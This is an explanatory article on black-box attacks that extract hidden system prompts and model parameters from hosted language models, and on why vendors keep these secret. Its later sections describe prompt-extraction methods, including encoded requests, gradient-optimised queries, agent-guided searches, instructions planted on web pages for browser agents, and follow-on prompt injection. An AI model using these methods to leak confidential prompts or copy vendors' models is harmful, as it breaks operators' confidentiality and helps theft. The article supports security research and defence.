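# Black-box extraction of system prompts and model parameters, and how vendors protect them as intellectual property

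## The attacker who can only send queries

Black-box extraction means recovering confidential information about an AI system by using it, without being able to look inside it. The companies that sell language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run them on their own servers. Customers send questions through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets their own programs query the model) and get answers back. They don't get the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute every answer. Vendors often also withhold the architecture, the training data and the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's text, all for commercial and safety reasons. But every answer depends on this withheld information, and over the past decade researchers have found several ways to infer it from the answers.

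### How a hosted model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives a vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs a vector h, a list of numbers that encodes the context. The length of that list, d, is called the hidden dimension and ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models.

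Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, lay out the remaining steps. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

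Here τ is the temperature, a setting that many APIs let the customer change. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and a more even 51%, 31% and 19% at temperature 2. The server draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. APIs that report probabilities usually give their logarithms, or logprobs, so a token with a 67% chance has a logprob of about −0.41. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so logprobs determine the logits only up to a shared constant.

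W has far more rows than columns. Whatever prompt the customer sends, z is a mixture of the same d columns, so the model's outputs all lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the 100,000-dimensional output space. Vendors tend not to publish the value of d.

The system prompt enters the calculation simply as more tokens. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of an answer r₁, r₂, … , given a system prompt S and a user's query Q, as

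P(r₁, r₂, … | S, Q) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | S, Q, r₁, … , rₜ₋₁)

Every factor is conditioned on S, so every token of every answer depends on it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. Vendors do label the two. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, developers and users have separate message types, and the model should follow the developer's instructions whatever the user sends. The labels set a priority, but they cannot keep the instructions from the model, which has to read them in order to follow them.

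### Stating what the attacker has

Security researchers begin by writing down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that a system "leaks" or "resists" has no definite meaning. NIST divides attackers into three types by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real outsiders know this much, and researchers mainly assume it to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the same interface as ordinary users, which is why NIST considers such attacks the most practical. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or has data that resemble the training set.

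Papers on prompt extraction, the recovery of a hidden system prompt, have a standard way of describing the black-box attacker. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker wants the content of the system prompt, knows only that a language model sits behind a chat API, and "can send arbitrary text inputs and observe the resulting text outputs". The attacker sees no weights or logits and is constrained by rate limits and a budget. Das and colleagues grant the same access but require the attacker to recover the exact prompt with no extra text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote client who adjusts each query based on earlier replies, including refusals, and may scatter the attempts among innocent requests. This attacker succeeds by recovering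 all or part of the prompt, in one reply or across several.

A threat model's exclusions matter as much as the powers it gives the attacker. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, so their results for a defence that watches one session don't show whether it would stop an attack coordinated across ten. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the API reveals only its reply, and they explicitly ruled out the use of response time. Two years later, Ellis, Wang and colleagues based half of their attack on response time in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

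A "black-box" attacker may also know more about the target than the term suggests. Carlini and colleagues assume nothing about the parameters' values, but they do assume that the model ends in the multiplication and softmax described above. Ellis and colleagues calibrate their timing measurements on open models with public designs, and they estimate the target's size as if it had the layout of a LLaMA model. Under NIST's definitions, these assumptions move the attacks slightly towards grey-box. Researchers still call them black-box because the knowledge is public and the attacker has had no privileged access to the target.

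### Grades of black-box access

Model extraction means using queries to recover a model's parameters or build a working copy of it. It goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). They attacked small predictive models on Amazon's and BigML's online services, which they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's model. One common type, logistic regression, has one unknown weight for each of its n input features plus one constant. The service returned a confidence value with each prediction, and inverting the formula behind that value gives a linear equation in the unknowns. About n + 1 random queries give enough equations to solve for the whole model. On Amazon, the researchers copied a digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also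 tested a countermeasure, returning the predicted label without the confidence value. Extraction still worked, though for some types of model it took up to 100 times as many queries.

The same trade-off between the detail in a reply and the price of an attack applies to language models. NIST notes that query access varies in how far the customer can steer the generation, by changing the temperature or adding a bias to chosen logits, and in how much information the model returns besides the text. Attacks on language models can be grouped by five levels of access.

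| Grade of access | What the attacker gets | What the grade adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated words | Enough to request a system prompt, quiz the model or collect answers to train a copy on |
| Text and timing | The words and the time they took | A rough measure of the computation behind each answer |
| One logprob per generated token | The logprob of each token that the server drew | Precise numbers from the output layer, one at a time |
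| Top-k logprobs with logit bias | The logprobs of the k likeliest tokens, and the power to raise or lower chosen scores | A way to bring any token into view and so rebuild the full list of probabilities |
| Full logits | The score of every token in the vocabulary | The whole vector z from a single query |

These levels of access don't form a strict ranking. An attacker can time responses at any level, so timing can be combined with whatever else the API exposes. An API may also offer logit bias without returning logprobs. The attacker can then increase a token's bias until it displaces the top-ranked token, and the bias required shows how far behind its original logit was.

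The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what the API exposes. Finlayson and colleagues calculated how many API calls it would take to recover the probabilities of all tokens after one prompt, for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000. An attacker needs about 20,000 calls with logit bias and the top five logprobs, and about 800,000 with logit bias and no logprobs. Full logits would provide the same information in one call, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned them. They first worked out the mathematics assuming access to full logits, then showed how to recover those logits from an API that exposes less.

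An attacker who sees only a single logprob and cannot set a logit bias has to wait for a token to turn up by chance before learning its probability. As a result, the method of Ellis and colleagues used between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack of Carlini and colleagues to estimate the hidden dimension to within 30%.

Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial vendors now limit their APIs to one logprob per token and have withdrawn logit bias. But OpenAI's reference page, which covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, still describes a logit bias from −100 to 100 and up to 20 top logprobs per position, with the caveat that support for settings differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models. So an attacker can't tell from a vendor's documentation alone which settings work and would have to try each model.

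Even without logit bias, a short list of top scores can reveal more than the customer asked for. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the top 20 logits could predict attributes the customer's query was not about. The classifier was less accurate than with richer access but still better than chance, with as few as 100 data points.

Timing is the hardest signal for vendors to withhold. By default, OpenAI adds random characters to its streamed answers to even out the size of the data packets. This protects against certain side-channel attacks, which use how a system behaves instead of what it answers. The padding hinders someone watching the network, but a customer can still measure how long an answer takes.

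### What there is to recover

Unlike the other targets, the system prompt is part of the model's input, so a model can repeat it just as it can repeat the user's last sentence. NIST's online glossary defines *prompt extraction* as any attack that tries to divulge the system prompt or other information in the model's context "that would normally be hidden from a user". This would include stored documents or tool descriptions that the vendor adds to the context without showing the user. Nayan and colleagues distinguish prompt extraction from prompt injection, which tries to override an application's instructions, and from jailbreaking, which tries to get past its safety restrictions. The same technique may serve all three purposes, but success at one does not establish success at another.

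No request can make the model output its parameters directly, because they appear nowhere in the input. An attacker has to calculate them from numerical outputs, so success depends on the grade of access. Design facts such as the hidden dimension, the number of layers and the total number of parameters are each a single number, which an attacker may be able to estimate from indirect evidence such as timing. To copy an ability such as writing code, an attacker does not need the target's weights, or even its size, if training another model on the target's answers produces the same skill.

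What counts as a successful copy depends on the purpose. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define three standards for models that sort inputs into classes:

- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct label on inputs from the real task.
- Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same label as the target, on some chosen range of inputs.
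- Functional equivalence requires the same output as the target on every possible input.

Accuracy and fidelity differ when the target model is wrong. If it labels a photograph of a wolf as a husky, an accurate copy should correct the mistake and a faithful one should reproduce it. A thief who wants a free substitute cares about accuracy, while fidelity matters to an attacker who plans to study the copy and use what they learn against the original.

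An attacker who can only send queries can at best recover a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output as the target for every input. In a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every output unchanged, so queries cannot reveal which set of weights the target uses. Even functional equivalence can be impractical to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks for which the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the width of the network. They also proved that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in general for large cases, even with both sets of weights in hand. NIST cites this work as proof that extraction itself is NP-hard, which is not quite what the theorem states. These results describe worst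 cases, and the same researchers extracted real two-layer networks almost perfectly.

A copy trained on a target's answers matches the target less closely on inputs unlike those both models have seen many times. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the target's exact training set-up. The copies agreed with the target on about 93% of ordinary test images, and fixing the random choices made in training barely helped. On random noise, agreement dropped to between 59% and 66%.

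Carlini and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. A high-fidelity copy would give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the target after any prompt, which is much harder than matching the target's score on a programming test. In distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, the goal is usually just to match the test score. Carlini and colleagues sought fidelity and achieved it for one layer, the matrix W.

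## What vendors keep secret, and why that makes this attacker realistic

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's hidden dimension, number of layers and total of 175 billion parameters, so nobody needed an attack to learn them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses less about the model. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. The report "contains no further details about the architecture (including model size)", and it also omits the hardware, the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

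Google did much the same that year with PaLM 2, whose size and architecture it "withheld from external publication". Carlini and colleagues quote both companies, but the line from Google gives no reason, so the justifications of competition and safety are OpenAI's. They take OpenAI to have meant that competition matters because the models are expensive to train, and safety because an attacker who knows more about a model can attack it more easily.

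OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret even in a chart that plots it. The chart, in the GPT-4 report, shows prediction error against training compute, to demonstrate that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, which lets readers judge the forecast without learning how much compute GPT-4 used.

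### What vendors disclose now

Vendors of closed models still withhold the items on OpenAI's 2023 list, above all the weights. Newer secrets include the system prompts behind most chatbots and coding assistants, which their makers spent time writing and testing, and the reasoning traces that reasoning models write while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that produce "a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". Vendors often hide this text or show only a summary, partly because a competitor could train a model on it.

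System cards, the safety documents that vendors publish with new models, are now very long but contain little about how the models were made. OpenAI covers GPT-6 Astra's data and training in a few sentences and does not disclose its size, architecture or compute. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long, Anthropic covers training data and process on one page. It describes the data as "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the preceding Claude models, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

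The European Union's AI Act has made a little more public by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the official form, which offers three ranges for the amount of text. OpenAI ticked the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens". It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It listed categories of websites its own crawler had visited, such as patent repositories and government resources, but gave no domain names. It also disclosed that it had generated some of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which might interest a competitor.

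*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scorecard, is the best source for comparing companies. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate disclosure about the company's flagship model. These models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The results below are for the items that matter most to an extraction attacker or a competitor.

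| Item | Companies disclosing it (of 13) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 5 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
| A detailed description of the architecture | 5 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
| The size of the training data | 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| The compute used in the final training run | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| The cost of building the model | 2 | IBM, Writer |
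| The main sources of licensed data | 1 | IBM |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 | IBM |

The top two rows list the same five companies. In this sample, no company that kept its weights closed described its architecture in detail, so anyone who wanted the design of a closed model had to infer it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero on the indicators covering the model itself. Google had named the type of architecture behind Gemini 2.5, a sparse mixture-of-experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the most basic of these indicators also requires the model's size and components.

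The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had changed the test, so not all of the fall reflects growing secrecy. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. The companies scored for the first time also included some of the most secretive. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's online summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

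Companies are also more secretive about some items than others. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned every point in a group of indicators that includes publishing the default system prompt for at least one product and letting users see the intermediate text behind an answer. But an outsider who reads one product's prompt can't be sure what the prompts in other products contain. The index also covers only companies that develop models, which leaves out the thousands of firms that build products on those models and write their own system prompts.

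Vendors can also release a model's weights without disclosing much about its training data. The AI Accountability Lab, which grades the training-data summaries required by the AI Act, gave a C to Google's summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model, mainly because it gave general answers where the form asks for detail. The lab also found that the summary differed only minimally from the one for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro models.

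### Why vendors hide the model and still answer strangers

Vendors keep their models secret because they are expensive to build, which is part of why an attacker with only queries is realistic. IBM estimated that it spent $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model: $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run and $2 million on the training and experiments that followed. The resulting weights are about eight billion numbers, which at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. A competitor who obtained the file would get the model for almost nothing. One who learned only the best training settings would still save part of the $2 million spent on finding them, so vendors guard their training methods as well as their weights.

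Granite is a small model, so its cost is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google spends. Those companies don't publish the figure. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models with the highest estimated compute disclose the least about it.

A vendor in this position has a reason to hide the weights and the recipe, but not every vendor finds it compelling. IBM gives away Granite's weights and scored 95 out of 100 on the index. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can choose how much to disclose, and they found that those selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those selling to both businesses and consumers. They suggest this is because business customers take on some of a model's risks and want assurances about how it was made. They also point to a motive that OpenAI did not mention in 2023. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, which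 give them a reason not to name their training data, whether or not a competitor could use the information.

But to make money from a model, a vendor has to sell its answers, and every answer is computed from the weights the vendor is trying to protect. A vendor that wants a mass market also can't sell only to people it knows. Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate that AI products reached 1.2 billion consumers in three years. So the vendor hides the model's internals but lets almost anyone with an account query it.

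Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, because that version will carry out certain biology and cybersecurity tasks that could be misused. The generally available Fable 5.1 has the same weights and differs only in its safeguards. The vetting therefore limits what strangers can get the model to do in those fields, but they can still send ordinary queries to the same weights and study the replies.

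Most outsiders can therefore only query a model. More than a billion people can send text to a commercial model, while access to a closed model's weights is presumably limited to some of the vendor's staff and a few partners. That difference in numbers is a good reason to study the query-only attacker first, though the most common kind of attacker isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

### Attackers who have more than queries

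Assuming black-box access can make attackers look weaker than they are. The cheapest way for them to improve is to practise on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Practice matters because extracted numbers are hard to check. An attacker who infers that a closed model has a hidden dimension of 4,096 can't confirm it through the API. On an open model, the attacker can look up the right answer and fix errors in the method before paying to query the real target.

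Carlini and colleagues tested their method on six open models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA 65B, before applying it to OpenAI's. For GPT-2 Small it gave a hidden dimension of about 757, while the published figure is 768. Because they had the weights, they could see that the model's vectors have 768 entries but effectively vary in only 757 directions, so the method had measured a real property of the model. On a closed model, the same gap would have looked like an unexplained error or gone unnoticed. When they moved on to production models, OpenAI worked with them to confirm that the attack had succeeded, which is another advantage a thief would lack.

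Practice on open models helps most when the target resembles them. Ellis and colleagues relied on this resemblance when they calibrated their timing measurements on open designs. Vendors that release open models alongside closed ones may be giving attackers especially useful models to practice on, but outsiders usually don't know how much the two have in common. The near-identical summaries for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro might equally reflect shared training data or a lawyer's reuse of the same vague wording.

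Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Wei and colleagues in which an adversary with access to the server hosting a model could recover the size of every hidden layer. A customer with only API access couldn't do this, but someone who rents space on shared hardware or works for the cloud provider might be able to.

Threat models for extraction leave out people inside the company. An employee who cannot open the weights may still hear colleagues mention a model's size or the method behind it. That employee would then know, without querying the model, what Ellis and colleagues needed many thousands of tokens to estimate.

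An outsider could also break into a company's internal messages and learn useful things about a model without reaching its weights.

Vendors must therefore also plan for attackers who do more than send queries, and they evidently know this. OpenAI encrypts GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, and has tightened the controls on who can use them, neither of which protects against a customer with an API key.

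A growing number of people also learn confidential details legitimately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately instead of publishing it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, objects that this leaves the public uninformed. Private disclosure can also weaken security, because regulators, auditors and outside testers may now know things about a model that a customer does not, and any of them could leak the information or be hacked.

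### Attackers who have less than a laboratory

The assumption that an attacker can send arbitrary queries can also be too generous. It fits a researcher fairly well, but a real attacker has to pay for each query, stay within a rate limit, pass any identity checks, and avoid a ban.

Prices matter little when an attacker asks a chatbot for its system prompt, which costs a fraction of a cent per attempt, but they matter for attacks on the last layer. *Behold Mythos!* lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose a vendor charged these prices for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000, and an attacker wanted the probabilities of all tokens after one 100-token prompt, generating one token per call. With logit bias and the top five logprobs, the 20,000 calls that Finlayson and colleagues calculated would cost about $21. With logit bias alone, the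 attacker would need 800,000 calls, costing about $840. At a hypothetical but not unrealistic rate limit of 1,000 calls a minute, the first method would take 20 minutes and the second more than 13 hours. Attacks on the last layer require all or much of this list of probabilities for each of thousands of prompts, which multiplies both the cost and the time.

Carlini and colleagues count an attack's tokens and queries separately, because tokens determine the bill and queries determine how long the attack takes under a rate limit. An attacker can sometimes make fewer queries but use more tokens overall by sending more tokens in each query.

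Price lists leave out the risk of losing the account, and researchers often don't face it. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's approval before they extracted parameters from its models, so they could send conspicuous batches of queries without worrying about a ban. Other researchers get their queries free or at a discount. Wan and colleagues found five companies, including Anthropic and Google, that disclosed giving outside researchers API credits. These conditions don't apply to a thief using a stolen credit card.

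The vendor can also change the target during an attack. After Carlini and colleagues reported their method, both OpenAI and Google modified their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The same model may also behave differently for different accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can be more cautious, across a wider range of risky subjects, with users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI describes this as a protection against dangerous requests and does not mention extraction. But a success rate measured on a researcher's unflagged account might not hold for someone flagged because of earlier queries.

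It is hard to say how much these controls slow a determined attacker. Rate limits and bans apply to accounts, and one person or company can open many. Vendors have accused competitors of using many accounts to collect answers on a large scale. Legal threats deter a business with assets more than an anonymous individual. An amateur curious about a system prompt needs so few queries that they may not trigger any of these controls.

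### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret, and the key is a short piece of information that users can change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

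A cipher machine's design is hard to keep secret because many people know how it works and the enemy may capture one. If the design leaks, replacing every machine in an army takes years, whereas replacing a key takes minutes. A designer who needs the whole machine to stay secret therefore relies on secrecy that will probably fail and that nobody can quickly restore.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a language model's architecture and training method are the design, and its weights are the key. The weights should stay secure even if the design becomes known. The comparison is useful, but weights differ from a cipher key in two ways. Nobody can feasibly work out a good cipher's key from its output, even if they choose the input, whereas a language model's answers are useful because they carry much of what it learned. A vendor also can't change the weights in minutes, because new ones require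 another training run. System prompts are easy to replace, but the new prompt influences every answer just as the old one did.

OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy relies on attackers not knowing the design, but this does not in itself violate Kerckhoffs's principle, which does not require anyone to publish their designs. Hiding the architecture can make an attack slower or more expensive, just as removing confidence values forced Tramèr and colleagues to send more queries. But it would be a mistake to build a defence that fails once the architecture is known, especially since Carlini and colleagues recovered the undisclosed hidden dimensions of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

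Companies also sometimes argue that describing their security would weaken it. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe how it guards its weights, at the level of detail they ask for, with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. This was an improvement on the end of 2024, when 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they were meeting them.

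### Two uses of the black-box assumption

Researchers assume black-box access to show how little an attack needs. If someone can recover a secret using only queries, an employee or intruder with more access can too, since they can send the same queries. This argument is sound as long as the researchers had no advantages that ordinary customers lack. For example, an attack that needs the score of every token is little evidence about commercial models until someone shows how to get those scores from an interface that vendors offer, as Carlini and colleagues did. Vendor approval, free credits and the absence of bans are subtler advantages, and a fair estimate of what an attack costs should allow for them.

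Attackers may know more than the text of the replies, even if that is all customers see. Vendors, and sometimes researchers testing a defence, assume otherwise. A defence that stops a thousand people who can only query the model may still fail against one who has practised on a similar open model or heard from an employee how the defence works. Suppose a vendor filters out replies that contain passages from its system prompt, and tests the filter on people who don't know it is there. If they fail to extract the prompt, the test shows only that the filter stops uninformed attackers. To find out whether it stops informed ones, the vendor would have to explain to the testers how the filter recognises a match and let them try again.

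The same mistake can affect what a company puts in a system prompt. If a developer includes a password because they assume users can't see the prompt, the password stays secret only until a user gets the model to repeat it.

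## Getting a model to repeat its system prompt

Many developers try to protect a system prompt by adding a line that tells the model not to reveal it. The model reads that line in the same stream of text as the user's request, and usually no separate program checks that it obeys. An operating system can block access to a file whatever the user types, but other text in a model's context, including the user's request, sometimes leads the model to ignore the secrecy instruction.

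Copying text from the context is also easy for a language model. Once it has written the opening words of its prompt, the rest is usually the most likely continuation. Vendors train models to refuse requests for hidden instructions, but the training can't cover every way of asking. Zheng and colleagues group extraction techniques by which of two weaknesses they exploit, using categories from earlier research on jailbreaks. Some techniques put the request in a form that the model never learned to refuse. Others exploit the conflict between its training to be helpful and its training to keep secrets, for example by claiming a legitimate need for the information.

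### Direct, disguised and re-encoded requests

The simplest attack is to ask the model for the text it has been given. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how often this worked on 11 models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They wrote five requests by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and tried them on 853 test prompts. An extraction succeeded if the attacker's best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The average success rate ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B to 95% on the largest Llama 2 chat model, with GPT-4 at 86%. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. Llama 2 and the GPT models used markers to separate the system prompt from the user's text, which evidently did not protect it. However, none of the 11 models had been told to keep its prompt secret.

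A request can also look like part of another task. Das and colleagues tried three designs: step-by-step instructions for writing out the prompt, examples of good and bad replies, and a request placed between innocent questions. They tested these on three small open models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, using prompts from three public datasets. They counted a reply as a success if its cosine similarity to the true prompt was at least 0.9, meaning that software rated the two texts as very close in content. On GPT-4.1, the success rate ranged from 29% to 80%, depending on the design and the dataset. On the dataset with the longest prompts, the step-by-step design succeeded more often on GPT-4.1 (80%) than on the older GPT-4 (46%).

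An attacker can ask for the system prompt in another language, a cipher or a file format. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that their models consistently protected against direct requests. GPT-4.1-mini leaked something from 96% of these prompts when asked for the same information in a common configuration-file format, but from only 7% when asked for it in Morse code. They suggest that a model treats conversion to a structured format as routine formatting and doesn't recognise it as disclosure.

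Those rates include partial leaks, because Sahu and colleagues used another model as a judge, and it counted any fragment or paraphrase of the prompt as a leak. They checked a sample of its verdicts by hand but give no figure for how often the human reviewers agreed with it.

### Queries optimised on a substitute model

An attacker can also search for the wording automatically. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) searches for a query of 8 to 16 tokens that makes a model repeat whatever prompt came before it. The search uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Calculating them requires the model's weights, so the attacker runs the search on an open model, using a small set of practice prompts, and then sends the finished query to the target.

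For a query q and practice prompts s of length nₛ tokens, the search minimises

L(q) = − Σₛ (1/nₛ) log P(reply = s | s, q)

The probability is the model's chance of writing out s after reading s followed by q. A low L means the model gives each token of each practice prompt a high probability. Exact copying is hard because these probabilities multiply. A model that samples each token with a 99% chance of getting it right reproduces a 100-token prompt perfectly only about 37% of the time.

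To make the search easier, Hui and colleagues first optimise the query to recover only the opening 30 or 50 tokens, then lengthen the passage in stages. At each step, the program uses the gradient to find possible replacement tokens and tests the most promising ones. The search takes about two hours on one data-centre graphics card for a seven-billion-parameter model. The attacker then sends several finished queries to the target and keeps the longest text that any two replies share.

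The researchers tested the attack on 50 applications on Poe, a platform where developers publish chatbots, choosing ones with public prompts so that they could check the results. They had optimised the queries on LLaMA 2 without knowing which models the applications used. Four queries together recovered the exact prompt for 68% of the applications, and a single query recovered it for 42%. The better of two sets of handwritten queries recovered it for 20%. Optimisation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the attack also asked for the reply in a slightly altered form that a filter would be less likely to recognise.

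### Searching with an agent

Zheng and colleagues gave the search to a coding agent, a model that can plan and run a series of actions by itself. It chose from 28 techniques that they had written in advance, half of them single messages and half spread over several turns. After each attempt, it gave every technique s a score:

score(s) = r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours techniques the agent has tried less often. Suppose that after ten attempts, one technique has worked three times out of four and another once out of two. Their scores are about 1.82 and 2.02, so the agent tries the second one next, even though its success rate is lower.

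To test whether this helped, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a known prompt and measured how closely the extracted text matched it. A plain request scored 0.80 however often the agent repeated it. The guided search scored 0.76 after three attempts and 0.89 after ten. On DeepSeek V3, an easier target, the guided search scored 0.75 after three attempts, while a simpler method, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests, scored 0.95 with the same number.

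They then ran the agent on 41 commercially available models from many vendors and reported success on every one. For 33 of the models, asking once for the model to reflect on its own instructions was enough. The closed models took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 1.3 for models that hobbyists and small companies had adapted from open ones.

### Targets that show only their actions

Many newer products don't show users everything the model writes. For example, an agent that operates a web browser may turn the model's text into clicks and keystrokes. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an existing attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and also when the application hid everything but the final answer.

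Their own attack starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, a list of tools and an output format, and fills it in section by section. After each reply, one model updates the draft and notes what is missing, and another writes the next query. They tested the attack on six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. They put the request on a web page for each agent to read, and the agent leaked its instructions in the text it typed. The recovered prompts contained between 4% and 77% of the true prompts' important terms, such as tool names and rules. They also tested five older attacks. On each agent, at least three of the five recovered none of these terms, but on one browser agent the best of them matched the new attack, at 27%.

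Li and colleagues also tested whether an extracted prompt helps with further attacks. They define the prompt's *adversarial utility* as the success rate of a later attack that uses it, minus the success rate without it. On chatbots, the later attack, a prompt injection, succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one from their method.

The whole increase is hard to attribute to the extracted prompt, because the wording of the injection also changed. One of the older extraction methods recovered only 0.3% of the important terms, which gave the attacker almost nothing specific to the target, yet the injection still succeeded 41% of the time with that method's output. The new wording, or the presence of any prompt-like text, may account for much of the increase. Separating these effects would have required also testing the new wording with an unrelated prompt.

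### Three measures of a match

These studies define success differently, so the same recovered text can pass under one definition and fail under another. The table scores four possible extractions of an invented 12-word prompt, "Answer questions about train tickets. Never offer a refund above 40 euros." Exact match requires the extraction to be identical to the prompt. Word overlap is the share of the prompt's words that appear in the extraction in the right order. For semantic similarity, software converts the two texts into vectors (lists of numbers) A and B and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, A·B / (|A||B|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The result depends on the software, so the last column shows only roughly what to expect.

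| Extracted text | Exact match | Word overlap | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure. Answer questions about train tickets. Never offer a refund above 40 euros. | No | 12 of 12 | Very high |
| Answer questions about train tickets. Always offer a refund above 40 euros. | No | 11 of 12 | Very high |
| I help rail passengers with fares and can't give back more than 40 euros. | No | 2 of 12 | Fairly high |
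| I'm a helpful assistant and I answer questions honestly. | No | 2 of 12 | Fairly low |

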